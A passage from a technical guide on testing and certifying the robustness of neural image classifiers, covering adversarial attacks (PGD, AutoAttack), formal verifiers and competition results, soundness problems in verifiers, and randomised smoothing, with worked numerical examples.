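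Those were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But a certification team does track clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, perhaps at several radii. The simplest precaution is to tune on separate validation data and keep the test set for the final decision. Researchers often break this rule, including some who work on certified training.

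### Projected gradient descent

A low failure rate on random inputs gives little protection against someone who looks for the failures. Attack-based testing does the looking in advance. For an image x with correct label y and a radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm, the baseline attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it makes the network's error larger.
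3. Move every pixel value by a small step a in the direction that raises the error.
4. Move any value that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε, or the range of valid pixels, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. If the network now misclassifies the image, stop and record a counterexample. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, perhaps with several random starts.

As a formula, one round is

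x_new = Π(x_old + a · sign(∇L(x_old, y))),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the correction in step 4. Take a pixel value of 0.500, a radius of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. Four steps upwards bring the value to 0.531, the edge of the permitted range, and step 4 cancels any further increase.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that the outcome of an attack depends on the number of steps, their size, the number of starts and the loss. A single large step, known as the fast gradient sign method, is much weaker than many small ones, and a network can even learn to resist only that single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step attacks at 8/255 that had a clean accuracy of 84.89 per cent but an accuracy of zero under stronger attack.

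PGD also fails when the gradient gives no useful direction. Some defences round values, add randomness or flatten the network's response, which makes the gradient zero or misleading. This is called gradient masking. PGD then finds no counterexamples and the network looks robust, even though counterexamples exist nearby.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove the tester's choices. Its settings are the same for every network, and its four attacks search in different ways:

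| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the usual training loss |
| APGD with DLR | the same, using a ratio of score differences that stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores |
| FAB | looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class |
| Square Attack | tries random square patches and uses only the network's scores, not its gradient |

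The second loss matters because a network's scores can be so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Square Attack does not use gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each break 30 images out of 100, and 20 of these are the same images, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70 per cent, but together they break 40 images and give 60 per cent. Robust accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31 per cent under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack.

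Running only part of a robustness evaluation can raise the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and used a quarter of the test images, and its figures were about half a percentage point above the official ones. A team comparing its own result with a published one should check that both come from the full evaluation.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks is public, so a defence can stop those attacks without being robust. A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. For instance, if the defence contains a step that hides the gradient, the tester can run the network unchanged but compute the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

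*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the long record of successful adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients, and got round all seven. A team led by Florian Tramèr then broke all thirteen defences it examined, published between 2018 and 2020, although many of the defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

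Errors in an attack can make a defence look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had cut the accuracy of a defence called a multi-resolution self-ensemble to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that the attack code had allowed perturbations beyond the permitted radius of 8/255, in one example reaching about 83/255. The defence kept some robustness when perturbations stayed within the radius. A tester should therefore measure how far each claimed counterexample is from the original image.

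### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted networks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that anyone has found, which it calls the best known robust accuracy. The current leaders at a radius of 8/255 are:

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Best known robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | about 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
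| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | about 267 million | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The numbers in the names give the depth in layers and the width relative to a standard design, which together determine the parameter count. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026.

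Robustness of this kind reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the clean accuracy of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The best ordinary network reached 99.5 per cent, almost six points above the top network on the leaderboard.

### A defence whose score fell

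Bunzel names a different network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28 per cent, which is its score under AutoAttack alone. The network uses MeanSparse, a 2024 defence added after training. When an internal value is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with that average, which removes small disturbances. Within that range, its output does not change with the input, so the gradient is zero and gives gradient-based attacks no direction.

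Testers then attacked the MeanSparse networks with APGD and BPDA. RobustBench lists the results for three of them, two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100:

| Original network | Best known, original | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Best known, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

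In all three cases AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points, but the adapted attack showed a loss. This removes the evidence for a gain but doesn't show that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, since an even stronger attack might also lower the original networks' scores. Other entries fell further, including a 2021 defence built on differential equations, which dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers reused counterexamples computed on the network it was based on.

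RobustBench's organisers still argue that AutoAttack is accurate for most of the networks they admit, because they restrict which kinds of defence can enter. Many entries do have the same figure in both columns. A team can rely on AutoAttack more for a plain network than for one with unusual components, for which it should also plan an adaptive attack.

### Why the score is only an upper bound

Empirical robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve, because a stronger attack may break images that earlier ones missed. Mangal and colleagues point out that it depends on when the test is run as well as on the attacks. The CIFAR-10 leader has an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. It misclassifies 6 per cent of the test images without any attack, and attacks have so far found counterexamples for about another fifth.

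A small five-layer network from 2020, much weaker than the leader on the same leaderboard, has a robust accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, and a verifier has proved that the true figure is at least 32.24 per cent. Because of this proof, the network's robust accuracy on the test images is known to within half a point. RobustBench lists no proved figure for the leader.

Sampling error comes on top of this. With 10,000 test images, the Clopper–Pearson margin on 73.71 per cent is about 0.7 points at 95 per cent confidence, so the true robust accuracy on new images could be as high as 74.4 per cent. The test gives no corresponding lower limit, because more images would make the estimate of the attack's success rate more precise but would not make the attack stronger. The margin is also wider than the 0.61-point gap between the leader and its MeanSparse version, so their order could be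 due to chance.

### What attacks are good for

Attacks run on almost any network. PGD needs only a gradient and Square Attack needs only the scores, whereas verifiers support a limited range of layers and sizes. Attacks also take little computation. Fifty steps of PGD take fifty gradient computations per image, while a verifier may run for 1,000 seconds on the same image without reaching an answer. A team can therefore attack every candidate model during development and run the verifier only on the few that withstand the attacks. It should also attack each image before trying to prove the network robust on it, since a counterexample makes that proof impossible.

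A counterexample is useful for more than computing the score, because the team can inspect it. If the altered image really looks like another class, the radius in the specification is too large. Otherwise, the error is in the network, and the team can use the image to repair it.

The team should check that the attack was strong before accepting a good score. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who advise testers to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and confirm that they have converged. Testers can quickly check convergence by doubling the number of attack steps. If this lowers the robust accuracy, the first figure was too high.

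## Proving a property of a trained network

The inputs that withstand the attacks go to a verifier, which looks for a positive lower bound on the margin between the true class and each rival. The following margin is small enough to work out by hand with each of the main methods:

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.2, for x from −1 to 1.

This network has one input, two ReLU units and one output. When x is negative, the first unit returns 0 and the margin is 0.2 − x. When x is positive, the margin is x + 0.2. The margin falls from 1.2 at x = −1 to 0.2 at x = 0, then rises to 1.2 at x = 1. Its true minimum is 0.2, so the property holds. A verifier has to prove the same property for networks with thousands of units, where nobody can graph the margin.

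### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method passes a range through the network instead of a single number. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second:

2·0 − 2 + 1.2 = −0.8.

This result is inconclusive. A margin of −0.8 would require ReLU(x) to be 0, which happens only when x is at most 0, and ReLU(x + 1) to be 2, which happens only at x = 1, so no input can produce it. Intervals give the range of each unit but not how the units vary together, and the resulting error usually grows with every layer. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but on a deep network not trained for certification, the final range is usually too wide to prove anything.

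### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the value entering a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. Such a unit is called stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly. If the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For an input z, these are

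αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so the second unit is stable and equals x + 1. The first is unstable. Replacing it by its lower line gives

m(x) ≥ 2αx − (x + 1) + 1.2 = (2α − 1)x + 0.2,

and the lowest value of this line between −1 and 1 is 0.2 − |2α − 1|. With a slope of 0 or 1 the bound is −0.8, no better than the interval bound. With a slope of 0.5 the terms in x cancel, the bound is 0.2 and the property is proved.

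DeepPoly and CROWN, the best-known methods of this type, choose between slopes 0 and 1 for each unit by a fixed rule, so they leave the example undecided. However, they improve the upper bound on the margin from 3.2 with intervals to the exact value, since the upper line gives (x + 1) − (x + 1) + 1.2 = 1.2.

In a deep network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each unit in the last layer with a line, collects terms, and repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. It uses the lower line for units with a positive coefficient and the upper line for units with a negative one. To draw these lines, the verifier needs l and u for every unit, which it finds by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. The amount of computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

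Some tools instead use zonotopes, which describe each value as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With x = e₁ as the input, the first unit becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, where e₂ represents the approximation error. The e₁ terms cancel in the margin, leaving 0.7 + 0.5e₂, which lies between 0.2 and 1.2. The zonotope proves the property at the first attempt, but partly by luck, since its slope is always u/(u − l), which happens to be 0.5 here.

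### Optimised slopes

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a better one without risking a false proof. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, for all the unstable units at once. In the example, the bound is 2α − 0.8 for slopes below 0.5, so its gradient is 2. Starting from α = 0 with a step size of 0.05, each step raises α by 0.1:

| Slope α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
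|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Every slope between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a positive bound, so the search does not have to find the best one. Each step needs about as much computation as a full linear relaxation, and a run typically takes tens of steps.

Better slopes are not always enough. A second margin over the same inputs, 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.6, has a true minimum of 0.1, at x = 0.5, but the best lower slope gives a lower bound of only −0.15. The subtracted unit, ReLU(x), needs an upper line. At x = 0.5 that line is at 0.75, while the unit's output is 0.5, and changing the lower slope cannot reduce this gap.

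### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave a problem undecided, the verifier can split it into smaller cases and bound each one. For the first margin, it splits at x = 0. The margin is exactly 0.2 − x on the left half and x + 0.2 on the right, so it is at least 0.2 on both. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the property. The same split settles the second margin, because the unit that made the bounds inconclusive becomes exact in both halves.

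Tighter bounds reduce the number of times the range must be split. With linear relaxation, the first margin takes three bound computations, one for the whole range and one for each half. With intervals alone, the right half still gives a bound of −0.8, and repeated halving takes nine computations.

If the constant in the first margin were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the minimum would be −0.1. No bound could be positive near x = 0, but the left half would have its lowest value at that point, and running the network there would confirm the counterexample. A complete verifier can refute a property this way even when an attack has failed to.

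Splitting the range of x works when there are few inputs, as with the five inputs of ACAS Xu. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would create 2³⁰⁷² cases. For images, verifiers therefore split on unstable units, assuming in one case that the unit's input is positive and in the other that it is negative. Once all the unstable units have a known sign, the network is a linear function in each case, so the search must eventually end.

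Bound propagation does not automatically take such an assumption into account. "The input to this unit is positive" describes an irregular region of images, while the bounds cover the full range of every pixel. In the example, the verifier would bound x + 0.2 over the whole range from −1 to 1 and again get −0.8. β-CROWN solves this with a multiplier β, which must be at least 0. Since x is positive in this case, subtracting βx can only lower the margin:

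m(x) ≥ x + 0.2 − βx = (1 − β)x + 0.2.

With β = 1, the bound is 0.2 over the whole range. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps, together with the slopes.

Later work mostly tries to reduce the number of cases. BICCOS, for instance, adds constraints, learned during the search, that rule out other combinations of signs. Kaulen and colleagues report that Clip-and-Verify, a technique new in 2025, can cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

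### Exact solving

Some verifiers hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, for each unstable unit. In the example, y = ReLU(x) becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + 1 − a, y ≤ a.

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then minimises 2y − (x + 1) + 1.2 and returns the exact minimum, 0.2. It usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In this example, that relaxation already gives 0.2, because y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x together imply y ≥ 0.5x, the line with the best slope.

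SMT solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. Here they search for an x between −1 and 1 with m(x) ≤ 0. If x ≤ 0, this requires x ≥ 0.2, and if x ≥ 0, it requires x ≤ −0.2. Both cases are contradictory, so no counterexample exists. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, worked this way. NeuralSAT, a current tool, combines the approach with bound propagation and records the combinations of signs that led to a contradiction, so it never explores them again.

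All these methods take the same input: a network, ranges for its inputs and a margin to bound.

| Method | Output | First margin | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | a range for every unit | −0.8, undecided | about two runs of the network | bounds too wide in deep networks |
| Linear relaxation (DeepPoly, CROWN) | a linear lower bound on the margin | −0.8, undecided | grows with the square of the depth | a slope that doesn't suit the property |
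| Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | the same, with tuned slopes | 0.2, proved | tens of linear relaxations | one pair of lines per unit is too coarse |
| Branch and bound (β-CROWN) | proof, counterexample or undecided | proved after one split | can double with each unstable unit | time runs out |
| Mixed-integer programming or SMT | exact minimum, proof or counterexample | 0.2, proved | can double with each unstable unit | time runs out on all but small networks |

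### Why the running time can explode

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. It is as hard as any problem in NP because one can rewrite a Boolean satisfiability problem as a network.

The 3-SAT problem asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if they violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. One output is 1 minus the sum of such units for all the clauses, so for such inputs it equals 1 only when every clause holds. A second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, which is zero only when each input is exactly 0 or 1. If the specification is that the first output never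 equals 1 while the second is zero, any counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do. A network with k unstable units can have 2ᵏ cases to check, or about a billion when k is 30.

This limit concerns the worst case. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random puzzles, half of which have a solution. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations, but according to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all 100 cases in 2026 with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. The original verification of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, took from seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds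 each.

The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network computes its function, not only on the function itself. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Running time is therefore hard to predict from a network's size or accuracy, so a team should measure it on a sample before promising a date.

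### The verification competition

The VNN-COMP organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an undecided result and −150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The 2025 round had 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for. The July 2026 round had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

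| Tool | Main technique | 2025 (max. 1,600) | 2026 (max. 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear relaxation, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | a mixture, including branch and bound | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bound propagation | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | star sets (a more exact relative of zonotopes) | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
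| CORA | zonotopes, branch and bound | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the newcomer Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck finished less than 3 per cent behind a tool that research groups have developed for years, and had no penalised answers.

The 2026 regular track can be broken down by type of network. SuperSimple, the other tool in this table, is a deliberately basic verifier that runs only an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting.

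| Network type | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,662 | 1,634 (98%) | 1,194 (72%) |
| Convolutional and residual | 1,087 | 985 (91%) | 299 (28%) |
| Complex (transformers, controllers and others) | 624 | 545 (87%) | 58 (9%) |

These percentages show how the tools compare, but they are a poor guide to how often a team will succeed with its own network, partly because several benchmarks leave out the easy images and 1,080 of the fully connected problems come from a single benchmark of small text classifiers. The winning team also tunes its settings for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout.

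A tool can also score points by reporting "proved" without a proof, because it is penalized only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. It gains points on average as long as fewer than one in 16 of its answers is penalized. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the extremes of the output and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs in 2026 and only two penalties. NNV can also fall back on a statistical method for large networks. A team therefore needs to know which mode of a tool produced a "proved" result before relying on it.

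### Size and architecture

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition. It proved only 123 of the 200 properties of two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and refuted none.

The comparison is not entirely fair. Some VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, and the time limit is 20 minutes per problem. The transformer properties allow all 3,072 input values to change by up to 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that were easy to prove or to attack.

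But part of the difference comes from the architecture, because a transformer multiplies internal values by each other. Splitting a ReLU unit at zero leaves a straight line in each case, which removes the relaxation error, but a product stays curved however often the verifier splits. For two values between −1 and 1, even the best linear lower bounds lie up to 1 below the true product, and halving the range of one value only reduces this error to 0.5.

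The number of inputs that can vary also matters. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems.

The vision transformers in the competition are far from practical. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The results therefore do not show whether anyone could verify a transformer of ordinary size.

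Even networks built for certification can overwhelm a verifier. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two were CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 2/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
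| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network. The verifier spent more than 16 days of computing time on those images alone.

### When the verifier is wrong

Other tools can expose a verifier's false proof by finding a counterexample, but this check may not be available on hard problems. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than any other tool. Nobody has refuted any of these results, so ACT received full marks, and α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark fell to 61.5. However, ACT was penalised for ten answers on two other benchmarks. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou also reported a 100 per cent success rate on a benchmark of vision transformers,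 and its results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for this situation by training networks with planted counterexamples. For each network, they altered ten random inputs by close to the full radius and assigned each altered input a wrong class. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify the altered inputs, but only by a small margin, because attacks would easily have found counterexamples with a large one. The other part trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else. Each new round of attacks tended to undo earlier progress, so they trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

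They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with AutoAttack and with projected gradient descent using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find, 206 of them in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined, the planted counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, which helps explain why the attacks missed them. Any verifier that reports a property as proved when one of these counterexamples violates it must contain an error.

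Three well-known tools have reported proofs of false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The library treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped, so it returned wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three networks, two of them vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

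Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share a library. For an important certificate, a team should use a second tool with separate code for computing bounds, such as PyRAT alongside α,β-CROWN. PyRAT returned no false results in this test, but it could not run on the transformers.

With less effort and no second verifier, the team can run many random inputs from the specified set through the network and compare every internal value with the verifier's bounds. In the example, if a faulty verifier had computed an upper bound of 1.5 for ReLU(x + 1), the input x = 0.8 would expose the error, because the unit returns 1.8. Passing this check does not prove that the verifier is free of errors. ACT includes a check of this type.

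### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers also write out a proof for a separate program to check. For the first margin, the proof would consist of the split at x = 0 and a short contradiction for each half. Suppose there were a counterexample on the left half. Then two conditions would hold:

0.2 − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0.

Adding them gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is false. On the right half, x + 0.2 ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 add up to the same contradiction. In larger problems, the proof lists a number to multiply each condition by before adding. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input set, that the multipliers are not negative and that each sum is a contradiction. Because it does not have to search, it can be a short program that uses exact fractions and that people can inspect line by line.

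The proof can be very large because it needs an entry for every case the verifier examined, and there may be millions. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production is also tied to particular verifiers, so it does not help with the many others. An alternative is to use a proof assistant to prove once that the verifier's code is sound. This would cover every later run without extra files, but the developers would have to redo part of the proof whenever they changed the code, and fast graphics-card code is hard to prove correct.

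Both approaches protect against errors in the search and the bounds, but not against the program misreading the network file. A checker would have caught the pooling error only if it had its own correct description of the layer.

### Attack first, branch and bound last

Because the methods differ so much in cost, a team should run them from cheapest to most expensive and stop at the first definite result:

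1. Run the network on the unaltered input. If the prediction is wrong, the input already counts as a failure.
2. Attack the input. A counterexample settles the matter.
3. Compute cheap bounds, starting with intervals if the network was trained for them, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. A positive lower bound for every rival class is a proof.
4. Run branch and bound on whatever is left, with a fixed time limit.

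SuperSimple's results show how many problems the second and third steps can solve. In the 2026 regular track, its attack found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN found, and its bounds, which take little compute, proved 544 properties, about 27 per cent as many. On a malware-classifier benchmark whose proposers do not mention removing easy cases, it solved 149 of 150 problems, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

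An attack's failure to find a counterexample is no reason to expect a proof. On the competition's version of SoundnessBench, SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems.

The standard-width network above misclassifies 1,646 of the 10,000 test images, so these drop out at the first step. The verifier proved robustness for 6,604 and left 658 undecided, so the remaining 1,092 must have counterexamples. The 658 undecided images used more than seven days of computing time. A team can always safely count them as uncertified, and spending more time on them makes sense only if they could change the decision. If the requirement is a certified accuracy of 65 per cent, the network has already met it on the test images. If it is 75 per cent, even proving all 658 would not be enough. At 70 per cent the outcome depends on them, and the team can try a longer time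 limit, a different splitting rule or another verifier.

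## Certifying by random sampling

Unlike verifiers, sampling methods need only the network's outputs, so they work with any architecture. Randomised smoothing, the most widely used, protects against an adversary but requires the team to deploy a modified classifier.

### From votes to a radius

The starting point is an ordinary trained network, the base classifier. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image, changing every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the base classifier is most likely to return for such a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a prediction as follows:

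1. Classify a few noisy copies, typically 100, and note which class gets the most votes.
2. Classify n new noisy copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute p_A, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the class's true share of the vote, for a chosen error probability.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the class with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

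The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. The second step needs new copies because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

The formula in the last step is a simpler form of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The runner-up cannot have more than 1 − p_A, and putting that in for p_B gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The simpler form is wasteful when the other votes are scattered over many classes. With σ = 0.5, shares of 45 and 10 per cent give a radius of 0.29 by the full formula, while the simpler procedure abstains.

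Now take σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, and suppose that 99,000 copies get the label "panda". The lower bound on the true share is 0.989, which is 2.29 standard deviations, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.14. If all 100,000 copies get that label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993 and the radius is still only about 1.9. Even a classifier that always answered "panda", and was therefore robust at any distance, could not get a larger radius from this sample:

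| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Certifying a small radius takes far fewer copies. At this noise level, a radius of 0.5 requires a share above 0.841, which 190 votes out of 200 are enough to show. A team that knows which radius its specification requires can therefore save most of the computation, but it must fix the number of copies in advance, as with a test set.

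### Why the radius holds

An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote cannot change abruptly. To find how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier, the one that gives the observed share of votes at the original image but loses the most votes after the shift.

That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with "panda" on the near side. Only the noise along the direction of the shift affects its vote, so its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to produce a share of p_A. A shift of length d brings the image closer to the boundary by d, and the share drops to

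Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, the worst-case vote share drops from 0.989 to 0.90 after a shift of 0.5 and to 0.61 after a shift of 1. It reaches one half at a shift of about 1.14, which is the certified radius. Someone who knows only the vote shares cannot certify a larger radius, because the base classifier might be this worst case. A real network usually isn't, so the true radius may be larger.

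The distance here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Most of the radii so far use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value by the full range of 255 brightness steps, or 100 values by about 25 steps each. But a typical ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by the same amount produces an ℓ2 distance 388 times that amount. The radius of 1.14 therefore covers changing every value by only about three-quarters of a brightness step. Covering a change of 8/255 in every value would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general conversion and warn that a mismatch between the certified norm and the attacker's can create unfounded confidence.

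### What the team has to deploy

The certificate applies to the vote, so a team that deploys the base network alone to save time has no certificate for that network.

Voting adds computation to every prediction. With ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 copies. A prediction without a radius needs fewer copies, and 100 took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close to pick a winner confidently. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent.

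An attacker can sometimes make the system refuse to answer by changing the input by just under the certified radius. The change may leave the right class with slightly more than half of the vote, which is too narrow a lead to detect with a small sample. The certificate limits the chance of a wrong class but does not prevent refusals. Where a refusal is dangerous, the team should certify a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

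### Choosing the noise level

More noise raises the ceiling on the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image. The figures are percentages of test images, and the columns after the first give certified accuracy at each radius:

| Noise level | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
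| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero in the first row comes from the ceiling of 1.60 for 10,000 copies, whatever the network does.

The last row shows their own method, which uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the best σ for each image. This classifier needs its own certified radius because an attacker might otherwise alter the image so that it picks a different σ, and the certificate would no longer apply. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, this raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

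It beats both fixed levels only in that neither of them does well at every radius. Up to a radius of 1.5, the fixed σ of 0.5 did better, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the classifier only for the last row. If the specification names a single radius, a fixed σ suited to that radius is simpler and probably better.

### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

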